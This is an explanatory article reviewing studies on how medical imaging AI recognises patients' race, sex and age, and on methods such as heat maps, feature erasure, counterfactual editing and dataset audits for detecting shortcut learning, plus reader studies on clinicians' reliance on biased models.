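The networks also recognized race in patients whose X-rays showed no disease, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95. Black patients tend to have denser bones, so the researchers capped pixel brightness at 60% to remove information about bone density. The AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and 0.945 at Stanford. Using images from a single hospital or type of equipment also made little difference.

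A network trained on data with equal disease distributions had a lower AUROC, 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may explain some of the drop, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest. How technicians take the image probably matters too, as Lotter later found.

### Looking for the part of the image that reveals race

An X-ray contains coarse patterns, such as the outline of the chest, and fine ones, such as the texture of tissue. Gichoya and colleagues removed one kind or the other from the Boston X-rays and trained new networks to identify patients' race from what remained. The networks did well without the fine patterns until the images were severely blurred. They also did well when coarse patterns were removed, even far past the point where the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

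Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.66 for images of 4 by 4 pixels, which is still better than guessing. Adding noise to the test images of a network trained on clear ones lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

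The researchers also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine cells. Networks trained with any one cell blacked out still reached 0.90 or 0.91, so a marker in one corner can't be the whole explanation. They then trained networks on one cell at a time, with these AUROCs for distinguishing white patients from the others:

| | Left | Center | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
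| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The published article says that one cell is usually almost as good as the whole image, which is a fair description of the top row but overstates the results in the others. In another test, a network trained on whole X-rays was tested on images showing either only the lungs or everything except the lungs. It scored 0.68 to 0.74 with the lungs alone and 0.85 to 0.87 without them, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for the whole image.

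Radiologists on the team examined Grad-CAM maps from the race networks and found no part of the body that the maps consistently highlighted. The researchers then covered the highlighted areas. The AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher, so those areas probably mattered to the network without being its only source of information. (They covered each area with a rectangle large enough to enclose everything above a low cutoff, and a rectangle of that size might do some damage anywhere.)

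Gichoya and colleagues call the heat maps "non-contributory", but the maps may still be faithful to the model. If race can be read from most of the image, a map that highlights a different place in each patient may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone identify the cue.

A different attribution method might do better. In *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to a network that recognizes race from chest X-rays. They checked whether the network could still recognize race from the highlighted area alone, and whether removing that area caused it to misidentify race. When the highlighted area covered 30% of the image, only RISE passed both checks. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network's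 score high.

This result is compatible with the grid experiment. Networks that never see one cell during training can learn to use the other eight, whereas a trained network depends on the cues it has already learned. RISE can apparently find the pixels a trained network needs. But 30% of a chest X-ray is a large area, and its outline does not show which property of the area reveals race. Konate and colleagues advise caution with heat maps in medicine, partly because a network may rely on low-level image features.

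### A map that was right about race

Heat maps were more useful for heart scans. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize race from heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 white volunteers, matched by age and sex. It was right 95.9% of the time. The Grad-CAM maps were strongest over the heart in only 6% of test images. In 42% they were strongest elsewhere in the body, for example over the fat under the skin, and in 50% over image artifacts, such as faint echoes of the skin and fat layers.

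Lee and colleagues then tested the maps by altering the images. Accuracy dropped to 55.4%, barely better than guessing, when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. Blurring just the heart lowered it only to 91.3%. The maps had correctly shown that the information about race was mostly outside the heart.

The finding also helped reduce a disparity in accuracy between Black and white patients. Programs that outline the heart's chambers can be less accurate for either group, depending on who is in the training data. When Lee and colleagues trained such programs on cropped images, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

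The heat maps came from the network that recognized race, not from the programs that outlined hearts. The researchers got an idea from the maps, and retraining the programs on cropped images showed that it was partly right. It is less certain that fat is the cue. The researchers report that race recognition fell to 55.4% when they also matched the volunteers for body-mass index. That would point to fat, but they report the same figure for cropped images, so it may be an error.

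### Comparing a diagnostic model's maps between groups

A hospital that needs to know whether a diagnostic network is biased could compare the network's heat maps for different groups of patients. Djoumessi and Berens did this in August 2026 with a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, using about 90,000 retinal photographs. The records included ethnicity for most of the patients.

They scale each heat map so that its values add up to 1, then average the maps of all patients in a group. The similarity of two groups' average maps, μ₁ and μ₂, is

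similarity = 1 − JS(μ₁, μ₂)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(μ₁, μ₂) = ½ Σ μ₁ log₂(μ₁/m) + ½ Σ μ₂ log₂(μ₂/m)

Here m is the average of μ₁ and μ₂, and the sums run over all positions on the map. Similarity ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Each group's score is its average similarity to the other four groups.

The table uses the dataset's group names. The last column gives the share of diseased eyes that were past the mildest stage, calculated from the number of photographs at each stage.

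| Group | Sensitivity | AUROC | Map similarity | Past the mildest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian origin | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 69% |
| Asian | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 51% |
| African descent | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Latin American | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 51% |
| Caucasian | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 54% |

Sensitivity differed by 23 percentage points between groups, while map similarity varied by only 0.03. A second attribution method gave lower similarities but an equally narrow range, from 0.85 to 0.88. Groups with higher sensitivity tended to have slightly less typical maps, though with only five groups this could easily be due to chance.

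Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the network relies on broadly similar visual evidence in every group. That may be true, but their score only weakly supports it, because they computed it only from photographs that the network classified correctly. A gap in sensitivity means that the network misses a larger share of diseased eyes in one group than in another, so the score leaves out the images that produce the gap.

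Averaging also hides differences between individual maps. Lesions can appear in different places in different eyes, and a map's similarity to its own group's average was only 0.53 to 0.57. If one group's maps highlighted lesions and another's highlighted healthy blood vessels, both averages could still be a blur over the middle of the retina.

It is also hard to say whether a similarity of 0.90 is high. On a map with two positions, two groups would score 0.90 if one had 68% of its attribution in the first position and the other had 32% there, which is a big difference. Comparing two random halves of the same group would show how high the score gets when there is no group difference.

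Differences in disease severity, shown in the last column of the table, may explain part of the disparity better than the heat maps do. Early retinopathy is subtle, and patients of Indian origin had fewer of these difficult cases. But the Asian group had the second-highest sensitivity with about as many mild cases as the remaining groups, so severity can't explain all of it.

### Features without locations, and locations without features

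Two studies from 2025 went beyond average heat maps. In one of them, *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to the 1,024 features near the end of a chest X-ray classifier instead of to the pixels. This gives each feature a share in the score and produces no heat map. They checked whether each of the five most influential features for an enlarged heart pushed the score in the same direction in different groups. Two of the five pushed in opposite directions depending on sex, three depending on age and two depending on race. Feature 950 reversed in all three comparisons.

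Such reversals, which Mottez and colleagues take as a sign of learned bias, can also occur when a network treats everyone identically. In a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 and an average of 2. If women average 3 and men average 1, the mean SHAP value is +0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, although the weight is the same for both. If "direction" means the sign of the mean SHAP value, a reversal shows only that the groups differ on that feature. The difference could be medically relevant, since 18.3% of the Black patients and 11.5% of the white patients had an enlarged heart.

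In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained biased networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI scans. In one training set, for example, most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other. On test data with the opposite pattern, the sex-biased networks did much worse than networks trained on ordinary data, so they had learned to use sex as a shortcut.

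The researchers could not easily see this in the Grad-CAM maps. They therefore divided the brain into standard regions and ranked the regions by attribution for three networks: the biased one, an ordinary one, and one trained to recognize sex or race. They subtracted the ordinary network's ranks from the other two sets and calculated the correlation between the differences. A high correlation would mean that the biased network had shifted toward the regions that reveal sex or race. They did this for two network designs:

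| | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, first biased training set | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second biased training set | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because subtracting the same numbers from two unrelated sets of ranks makes the differences correlate. If all three sets vary equally, the expected correlation is about 0.5. Only the 0.85 is far above that, and both results for race are below it. The researchers used a permutation test to account for this, and three of the six results remained significant: both results for the first sex-biased training set and, oddly, the correlation of 0.08 for race.

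The study gives some evidence that heat maps can contain traces of a sex shortcut that people can't see, as Cardozo and colleagues found with toy shapes. The evidence for race is much weaker, partly because the data included few Black patients. To use the method, a hospital would also need an ordinary version of its network. If it could train one, it could compare how well the two versions diagnose women and men, which is how Achara and colleagues showed that the shortcut existed.

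### A map shows where, not what

Heat maps can hide race or gender bias partly because CAM and Grad-CAM add up all the weighted features at each position, so the map doesn't show how much each feature contributed. Suppose a classifier has one feature for fluid and another for a tissue texture that is more common in one racial group, each with a weight of 1. At the base of the lung, one patient has values of 2 for fluid and 0 for texture, and another has 1 for each. The map shows 2 there for both patients. If the rest of the image is the same, their maps and scores are identical, even though texture contributes half of the second patient's value at that position.

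A heat map can reveal a race or gender cue more easily when the cue is in a different place from the evidence the network should use. The doctor-and-nurse network used faces, which are separate from relevant evidence such as stethoscopes, and the MRI network used areas outside the heart. In chest X-rays, however, a network could recognize race to some extent from the lungs alone, so a map that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out race as a cue.

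SHAP values for separate features, like those Mottez and colleagues computed, avoid this problem because they don't add the features together. But nobody knows what feature 950 measures. To find out, someone would have to change a specific property of the image and see how the feature's value changes.

### Signals spread over the whole image

A heat map also has no particular location to highlight when a cue is spread across the whole image. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 to the raw score of every patient in one group, spread evenly over the image. This could raise a patient's final score from 0.50 to 0.62 and turn a negative result into a positive one. The CAM would be faithful, but its value would rise by only 0.5 at every position. Nobody would notice that on a color scale that runs up to 31.25, the highest value on Chapagai and colleagues' maps, because it is less than 2% of the range.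 Adebayo and colleagues had similar trouble with a blurred background.

The experiments on chest X-rays suggest that information about race is spread widely across those images, since networks could recognize race from most of the nine cells and from either fine or coarse patterns. But the heart scans show that this isn't true of every kind of image. Researchers also trained the chest X-ray networks to recognize race, whereas a diagnostic network that uses race might rely on only one of the cues, perhaps one with a definite location.

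### Error rates belong to groups

A heat map can't show a disparity in error rates, because it is computed without the decision threshold. If a hospital raises its threshold for effusion from 0.45 to 0.65, the network may miss many more cases in one group than in another, but every heat map stays the same.

Comparing maps between groups would not solve this, because Djoumessi and Berens scale every map to add up to 1, which removes the overall strength of the evidence. If one group's maps had the same shape as another's but half the strength, the similarity would be a perfect 1, even if most of the first group's scores fell below the threshold. Unscaled maps would preserve the difference, but the average value of a CAM map is the raw score minus a constant, so comparing the groups' scores directly would give the same answer with less work.

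This objection applies to finding disparities between groups. A heat map could still, in principle, help to show whether a network used a patient's race in a particular diagnosis, because that question concerns a single image, but only if the cue had its own location. Finding a disparity requires correct diagnoses for many patients and a record of each patient's group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing models by race, sex and age, and including patients' self-reported race in image collections where possible.

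## Other ways to test whether a model uses race or sex

Comparing error rates can show that a diagnostic model misses more disease in women than in men, but not whether it uses a patient's sex to make a diagnosis. Heat maps rarely show that either. A more direct test is to remove or alter the information about sex and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Erasing age and sex from the features

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested six foundation models, large networks that turn an image into a list of features usable for many different diagnoses. Sharma applied three to retinal photographs and three to chest X-rays, then trained simple classifiers on each model's features. The classifiers had to detect glaucoma in two collections of photographs, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and an enlarged heart or an effusion in the NIH X-rays. There were 12 combinations of model and task.

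To erase sex, Sharma first subtracts one sex's average features from the other's. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction, d, along which the features of women and men differ. The next step removes from each patient's features, x, whatever lies along that direction:

x̃ = x − (x · d) d

Here x · d means multiplying each feature by the matching entry of d and adding up the products. Age has its own direction, computed from the difference between patients aged 60 or over and younger patients.

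In the invented network that added two features to get its disease score, women had average features of 2.5 and 0.5, and men had 1.5 and 1.5. Erasing the difference between these averages changes the healthy woman's features from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, and the diseased woman's from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, which are exactly the men's values. Nobody could then tell the women from the men by their features, but the disease scores stay the same, at 2 for healthy patients and 4 for diseased patients.

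After Sharma erased age and sex and retrained the real classifiers, their AUROC fell in all 12 combinations, by 0.008 to 0.090. Removing any two directions might reduce accuracy somewhat, so Sharma also shuffled the ages and sexes among the patients, computed directions from the shuffled records and erased those instead. Erasing the real directions reduced performance more every time.

### Shortcut or biology

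A loss like this has two possible explanations. Glaucoma is far more common in old people, and both glaucoma and aging change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The classifier may treat old-looking eyes as diseased, which would cause false alarms in healthy old people. It is also possible that glaucoma makes an eye look older, so that erasing information about age also erases real evidence of glaucoma.

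To separate the two, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, then repeated the training and erasure using only these pairs. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer predict who is ill, so a classifier gains nothing by using them as a shortcut, and erasing them should not reduce its performance. But if glaucoma itself makes an eye look older, the diseased eye in each pair will still look older than the healthy one, and erasing age should still reduce performance.

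The table gives the largest loss of AUROC among the three models for each task. The losses after matching are averages over 20 random pairings, minus the loss from erasing shuffled directions.

| Task | All patients | Matched on age | Matched on age and sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.022 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart | 0.026 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
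| Effusion | 0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

Matching on age alone left a consistent loss in four of the 12 combinations, which someone might have mistaken for biology. The loss disappeared when Sharma matched on sex too, though PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on both. The test sometimes showed a false loss of up to 0.005 in cases known to be pure age shortcuts, so Sharma puts its resolution at 0.005. No loss in the fully matched data came close to that size, and Sharma concludes that a shortcut is the best explanation in every case.

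This conclusion is better supported for chest X-rays than for eyes. To check that the test could detect real biology, Sharma altered the features of diseased patients so that they looked slightly older to the model. For enlarged hearts, this raised the loss among all patients from 0.023 to 0.048 and left a loss of 0.010 after matching, twice the resolution. For glaucoma in ODIR-5K, it raised the loss among all patients from 0.022 to 0.081 but left only 0.004 after matching. So biology could account for the entire real loss of 0.022 for glaucoma, and the test might not detect it. Sharma attributes this to the classifier's ability to rebuild much of the erased evidence from other features.

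"Shortcut" also has a broad meaning here, covering any use of the fact that diseased patients in the data tend to be older or of one sex. In PAPILA, the healthy people are younger because of how the dataset was put together, so that pattern may not hold in a clinic. But glaucoma does become more common with age, and a classifier that took this into account might make fewer mistakes overall while making more on healthy old people.

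The experiments also confirm that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much it relies on it. On PAPILA, the features of the general-purpose model DINOv2 revealed less about age than those of RETFound, a model for retinal images, yet erasing age information lowered DINOv2's AUROC by 0.090 and RETFound's by only 0.057. Further training on PAPILA left RETFound's AUROC at about 0.83 but nearly doubled the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes, from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A hospital could check this correlation in a commercial product because the check needs only the model's scores, not its features, but it can't tell whether the correlation comes from a shortcut or from biology.

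Erasure is less useful for repairing a model. After Sharma erased age from RETFound's features for ODIR-5K, simple classifiers could no longer recover it, but a small neural network still recovered it as well as before, with an AUROC of about 0.72. The study also could not examine race because none of its datasets record it.

### Training networks to encode more or less

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether diagnostic networks use age or race as a shortcut. For age, they gave a network a second output that predicts the patient's age, and used it during training to either strengthen or weaken the information about age in the network's features. They trained 125 networks this way, at 25 different strengths, and checked whether error rates varied more with age in networks that encoded age more strongly,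 as would be expected if the networks used age as a shortcut.

For effusion in the NIH radiographs, the correlation between encoding and disparity was weak (0.22) but statistically significant. When the researchers removed patients from the training data so that those with effusion were 11 years older on average, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was no longer significant. Sharma also found an age shortcut for effusion in the NIH data using a different method and different networks, so this result is fairly solid.

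Brown and colleagues then compared networks that encoded age about equally strongly. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age in networks trained on the unbalanced data, and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data. Measuring encoding alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

For enlarged hearts in the Stanford data, networks that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.47. This is better evidence of a race shortcut than the correlation Yang and colleagues found across their models, because Brown and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly their networks encoded race. Some of these networks were also fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

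The test applies to a training method, so it can't be run on a finished product. It also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and a negative result can be hard to interpret. In a skin classifier that was less sensitive to acne in older patients, the correlation was 0.18, which was not significant. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the difference, but 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

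### Editing the image until the diagnosis changes

These tests can show that a model uses age or race, but not which part of the image reveals it. Counterfactual images can help. They are real images edited so that the classifier gives a different diagnosis, and the edits suggest what it responds to.

Alex DeGrave, who led the study of COVID-19 shortcuts, later applied this method to skin cancer with Cai and other colleagues. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), examined five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a generative model, a network that produces images, to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was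 which, and recorded the differences.

The most common difference was that one lesion was darker, which dermatologists also consider when they look for melanoma. In photographs taken without a dermatologist's magnifier, the second most common was darker skin around the lesion. Darker surrounding skin pushed all five classifiers toward "malignant", and it was most prominent for a classifier trained only on light skin. The classifiers could be relying on skin color, but in some pairs only the edge of the lesion or an area in shadow was darker.

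DeGrave and colleagues' counterfactuals suggested that a pink tint made one classifier more likely to answer "benign" and another more likely to answer "malignant". The researchers confirmed this by tinting 20,260 photographs directly, and the scores moved as predicted. They had no reliable way to change most other cues one at a time, including the skin around the lesion. How often a cue appears in the counterfactual pairs is also only a rough guide to its importance, because it depends on what the generative model tends to change and what dermatologists notice.

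*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses StylEx, a Google method that tries to change one visual property at a time. StylEx trains an image generator to preserve whatever affects the classifier, then turns each of the generator's internal settings up and down and keeps those that most change the classifier's output. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then looks at the results and suggests explanations.

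One classifier predicted low hemoglobin from photographs of the eye, and adding thicker eyeliner raised its score. Eyeliner also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female, and low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel suspected that the classifier had learned this association. It also responded to less prominent blood vessels on the surface of the eye, which are a real sign of low hemoglobin.

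The results for race are harder to interpret. In chest X-rays, more visible bones raised the predicted chance that a patient was Black, and higher collarbones lowered it. The panel had expected the opposite for collarbones, because they appear higher on bedside X-rays and Black patients are hospitalized more often. It then suggested that white patients might be overrepresented among the bedside images in this collection. That may be right, but the panel had an explanation for either result and hasn't tested the one it settled on. Lang and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses and report that experts could not make sense of some of the changes. The network predicted race, not disease, so these cues don't necessarily affect diagnosis.

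Editing can introduce errors. *TACE* (2024), which proposes another way to make counterfactuals, criticizes StylEx for often changing the shape of the organ, so a doctor may see anatomy that doesn't match any real condition.

Another test is to edit the patient's sex in an image and check whether the diagnosis changes. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a test that makes 16 versions of each chest X-ray, one for each sex at each of eight ages from 20 to 90, and measures how much an effusion classifier's score varies across them. This tests directly whether the classifier relies on these attributes. In principle, it can detect a classifier that adds a fixed amount to every woman's score, which comparing AUROC in women and men would miss.

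The test works only if the edit changes sex and nothing else that matters. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits sex in photographs of faces and uses written guidelines to filter out images where other characteristics also changed. People can check this in a face, but they could not check an edit of race in a chest X-ray, because even radiologists can't see race there.

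### Features and attention heads

Some researchers look for the part of a network that responds to a shortcut. Two studies from late 2026 did this for chest X-rays. Neither tested race or sex, but their methods could in principle apply to both.

Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which mix information between image patches in different ways at the same time. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network with 144 heads. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as much attention as the middle of the image. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in those 123 images and did not rise in the others.

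They then disabled the head in a diagnostic network. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favored the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. Disabling two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information in many places, so removing a few heads doesn't remove the shortcut. But the text may have little effect on the diagnosis, which would explain the results at least as well. The researchers had found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, and that network could not have learned that the text predicts disease. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a better test of whether the diagnostic network relies on it.

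Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, went further and tried to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier on 1,152 radiographs in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a chest drain and no other patient did. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the features as a much longer list. Their list had 12,288 features, with only 64 active at a time. The aim is for each new feature to represent one recognizable thing.

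The researchers used a language model to score how likely each of 120 new features was to be a spurious cue. These were the features that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax. The model had no labels showing which patients had drains, but it identified features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers then used the high-scoring features to penalize the classifier for relying on these cues.

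They divided patients into four groups, by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain, and reported the accuracy for the group with the lowest score. It was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. That is a real improvement, but guessing would give 50%. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the figure by four percentage points. The language model worked without drain labels, but Fel and colleagues chose their settings on a validation set that had them.

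The approach depends on a person or a model recognizing what a feature represents. A drain is easy to recognize, but a texture associated with race might not be. A feature can also represent more than one thing. Sharma also trained sparse autoencoders on the retinal models, and seven of the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma in RETFound were among the 20 that best predicted age.

### Describing the difference between two sets of images

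*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two large sets of radiographs and describes their differences in words. A language model takes 20 images from each set, with computer-written captions, and proposes differences. A second model uses all the images to score each proposal by how much better it fits the first set than the second. The best proposals go back to the language model for another round, in which it can zoom in on parts of the images.

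RadDiff was tested on 57 pairs of image sets, and radiologists had checked the main difference in each pair. Its first answer was right 47% of the time, counting partial matches as half, but only 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. An earlier system for general images scored 2% overall. A plausible description from RadDiff therefore still needs checking, especially when the difference is subtle.

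Shen and colleagues trained a network to recognize race from X-rays, then compared the X-rays it confidently labeled as white with those it confidently labeled as Asian. The X-rays labeled as white more often showed certain catheters and breathing tubes, while seven of the top ten descriptions of those labeled as Asian stressed that the lungs looked normal. The researchers conclude that the network underdiagnoses Asian patients, but it only predicts race and makes no diagnoses. The Asian patients in the sample may have been healthier or younger, and the researchers did not match patients by health or age.

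The system could be more useful for studying disparities if researchers used it to compare, for example, the effusions a diagnostic model missed in women with those it found. Its descriptions might suggest why the model fails, though researchers would still have to test them.

### Auditing a dataset before training

The last approach needs no diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, developed an audit called G-AUDIT that looks for available shortcuts in a dataset. It gives every recorded property of the images two numbers. Utility measures how much knowing the property helps to predict the diagnosis:

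utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the property A is known. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the property from the image. G-AUDIT can train separate networks for diseased and healthy patients so that they don't use signs of the disease to predict the property. A property is a likely shortcut only if its detectability is high and knowing it greatly reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis, because a model can't exploit a cue it can't detect and gains nothing from one that doesn't predict the diagnosis.

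These are the results for a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task is to tell malignant from benign ones:

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

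The year and the image size probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, and the network could detect the original size even after the researchers resized every image. To estimate how much relying on such cues could hurt performance, they added an artificial mark that predicted the diagnosis about as well, trained a classifier, and reversed the relation between mark and diagnosis in the test images. In this worst case, AUROC fell by about 0.2. An audit that considered only age, sex and skin color would have missed the largest risks.

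G-AUDIT can assess only properties recorded in the dataset. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler, which a model could learn to associate with cancer. The audit would detect this directly only if someone had recorded which images contained rulers. A high score doesn't prove that a property is a shortcut, since real evidence of disease is also useful and detectable. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts to judge which properties are shortcuts.

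A classifier may work better on some skin colors than others even if skin color has a utility of zero in its training data. If every patient in a dataset had light skin, skin color could not predict the diagnosis, so its utility would be zero. Yet among the classifiers DeGrave and colleagues examined, the one trained only on light skin had the most prominent response to darker skin around the lesion.

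## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An auditor can test a model for shortcuts on thousands of images, but a doctor usually sees one image, one answer and perhaps one explanation. Developers and regulators hope that explanations will protect patients by helping doctors spot and ignore answers based on bad reasons. Researchers test this in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose cases with and without explanations.

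Reader studies measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Reported trust is how much clinicians say they trust the model, or how sure they feel of a diagnosis they made with its help. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of diagnoses they get right. Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

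Explanations can make doctors more accurate while making their reliance on a model less appropriate. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows 75% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice diagnoses 72 patients correctly, 60 by following right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice. If explanations make the model more persuasive and the doctor follows 90% of its advice, whether right or wrong, the total rises to 74, but the doctor accepts wrong advice for 18 patients instead of 8. If the model were right about only 50 patients, the same change would lower the total from about 68 to 50.

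### A biased model with an obvious heat map

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test, a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states worked through nine cases online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each case gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, considering each diagnosis separately.

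The clinicians judged two cases without AI, six with a model's ratings, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In the two cases without AI, 73% of their judgments were correct. The model was deliberately biased in three of the six AI cases, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone.

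One deliberately biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper about language models in urology, mentions obesity as another planted bias.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of the heat maps. The sound model's map highlights part of one lung of a patient with pneumonia. The other map comes from a network that the researchers trained to predict age but presented to the clinicians as a pneumonia model. It highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed that patient with pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

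These are the changes in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points:

| | Rating alone | Rating and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the decline came from clinicians accepting diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have.

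This test was very favorable to heat maps. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers thought the biased maps were obvious, because they highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and expected the clinicians to notice. Mistakes by real classifiers are rarely this obvious from their heat maps. Chapagai and colleagues found that nearly all the maps for false flags were concentrated on the chest, just like the maps for correct flags.

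The clinicians treated patients on hospital wards and may not have known how to read a heat map. Radiologists might have done better. The participants were also younger than average and took part through a web survey, and each saw only three biased ratings, which gave them little chance to learn that something was wrong. Still, most hospital doctors who will see such maps are in the same position.

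Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives an example of gender bias. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that women are at low risk. A doctor who relied on the model would pass the bias on to new patients. The map for such a model might well highlight the heart, which would look more sensible than a map that highlights the ribs.

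### What an explanation adds to a good prediction

When the model is sound, most of the benefit to clinicians seems to come from its prediction. In a study described by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could also have come from looking at the scan again. When the heat maps prompted the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

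In clinical practice, a prediction with a heat map may not change physicians' decisions. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received predictions and heat maps while reading chest radiographs for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, much as Copenhagen's dispatchers had rarely acted on cardiac arrest alerts.

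Richer explanations have done a little better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that names recognized signs of melanoma or of a harmless mole and marks where they are. Dermatologists trusted it more than an ordinary AI and felt surer of their diagnoses. Their accuracy did not improve correspondingly, so measuring trust alone would have made the explanations look more successful than they were.

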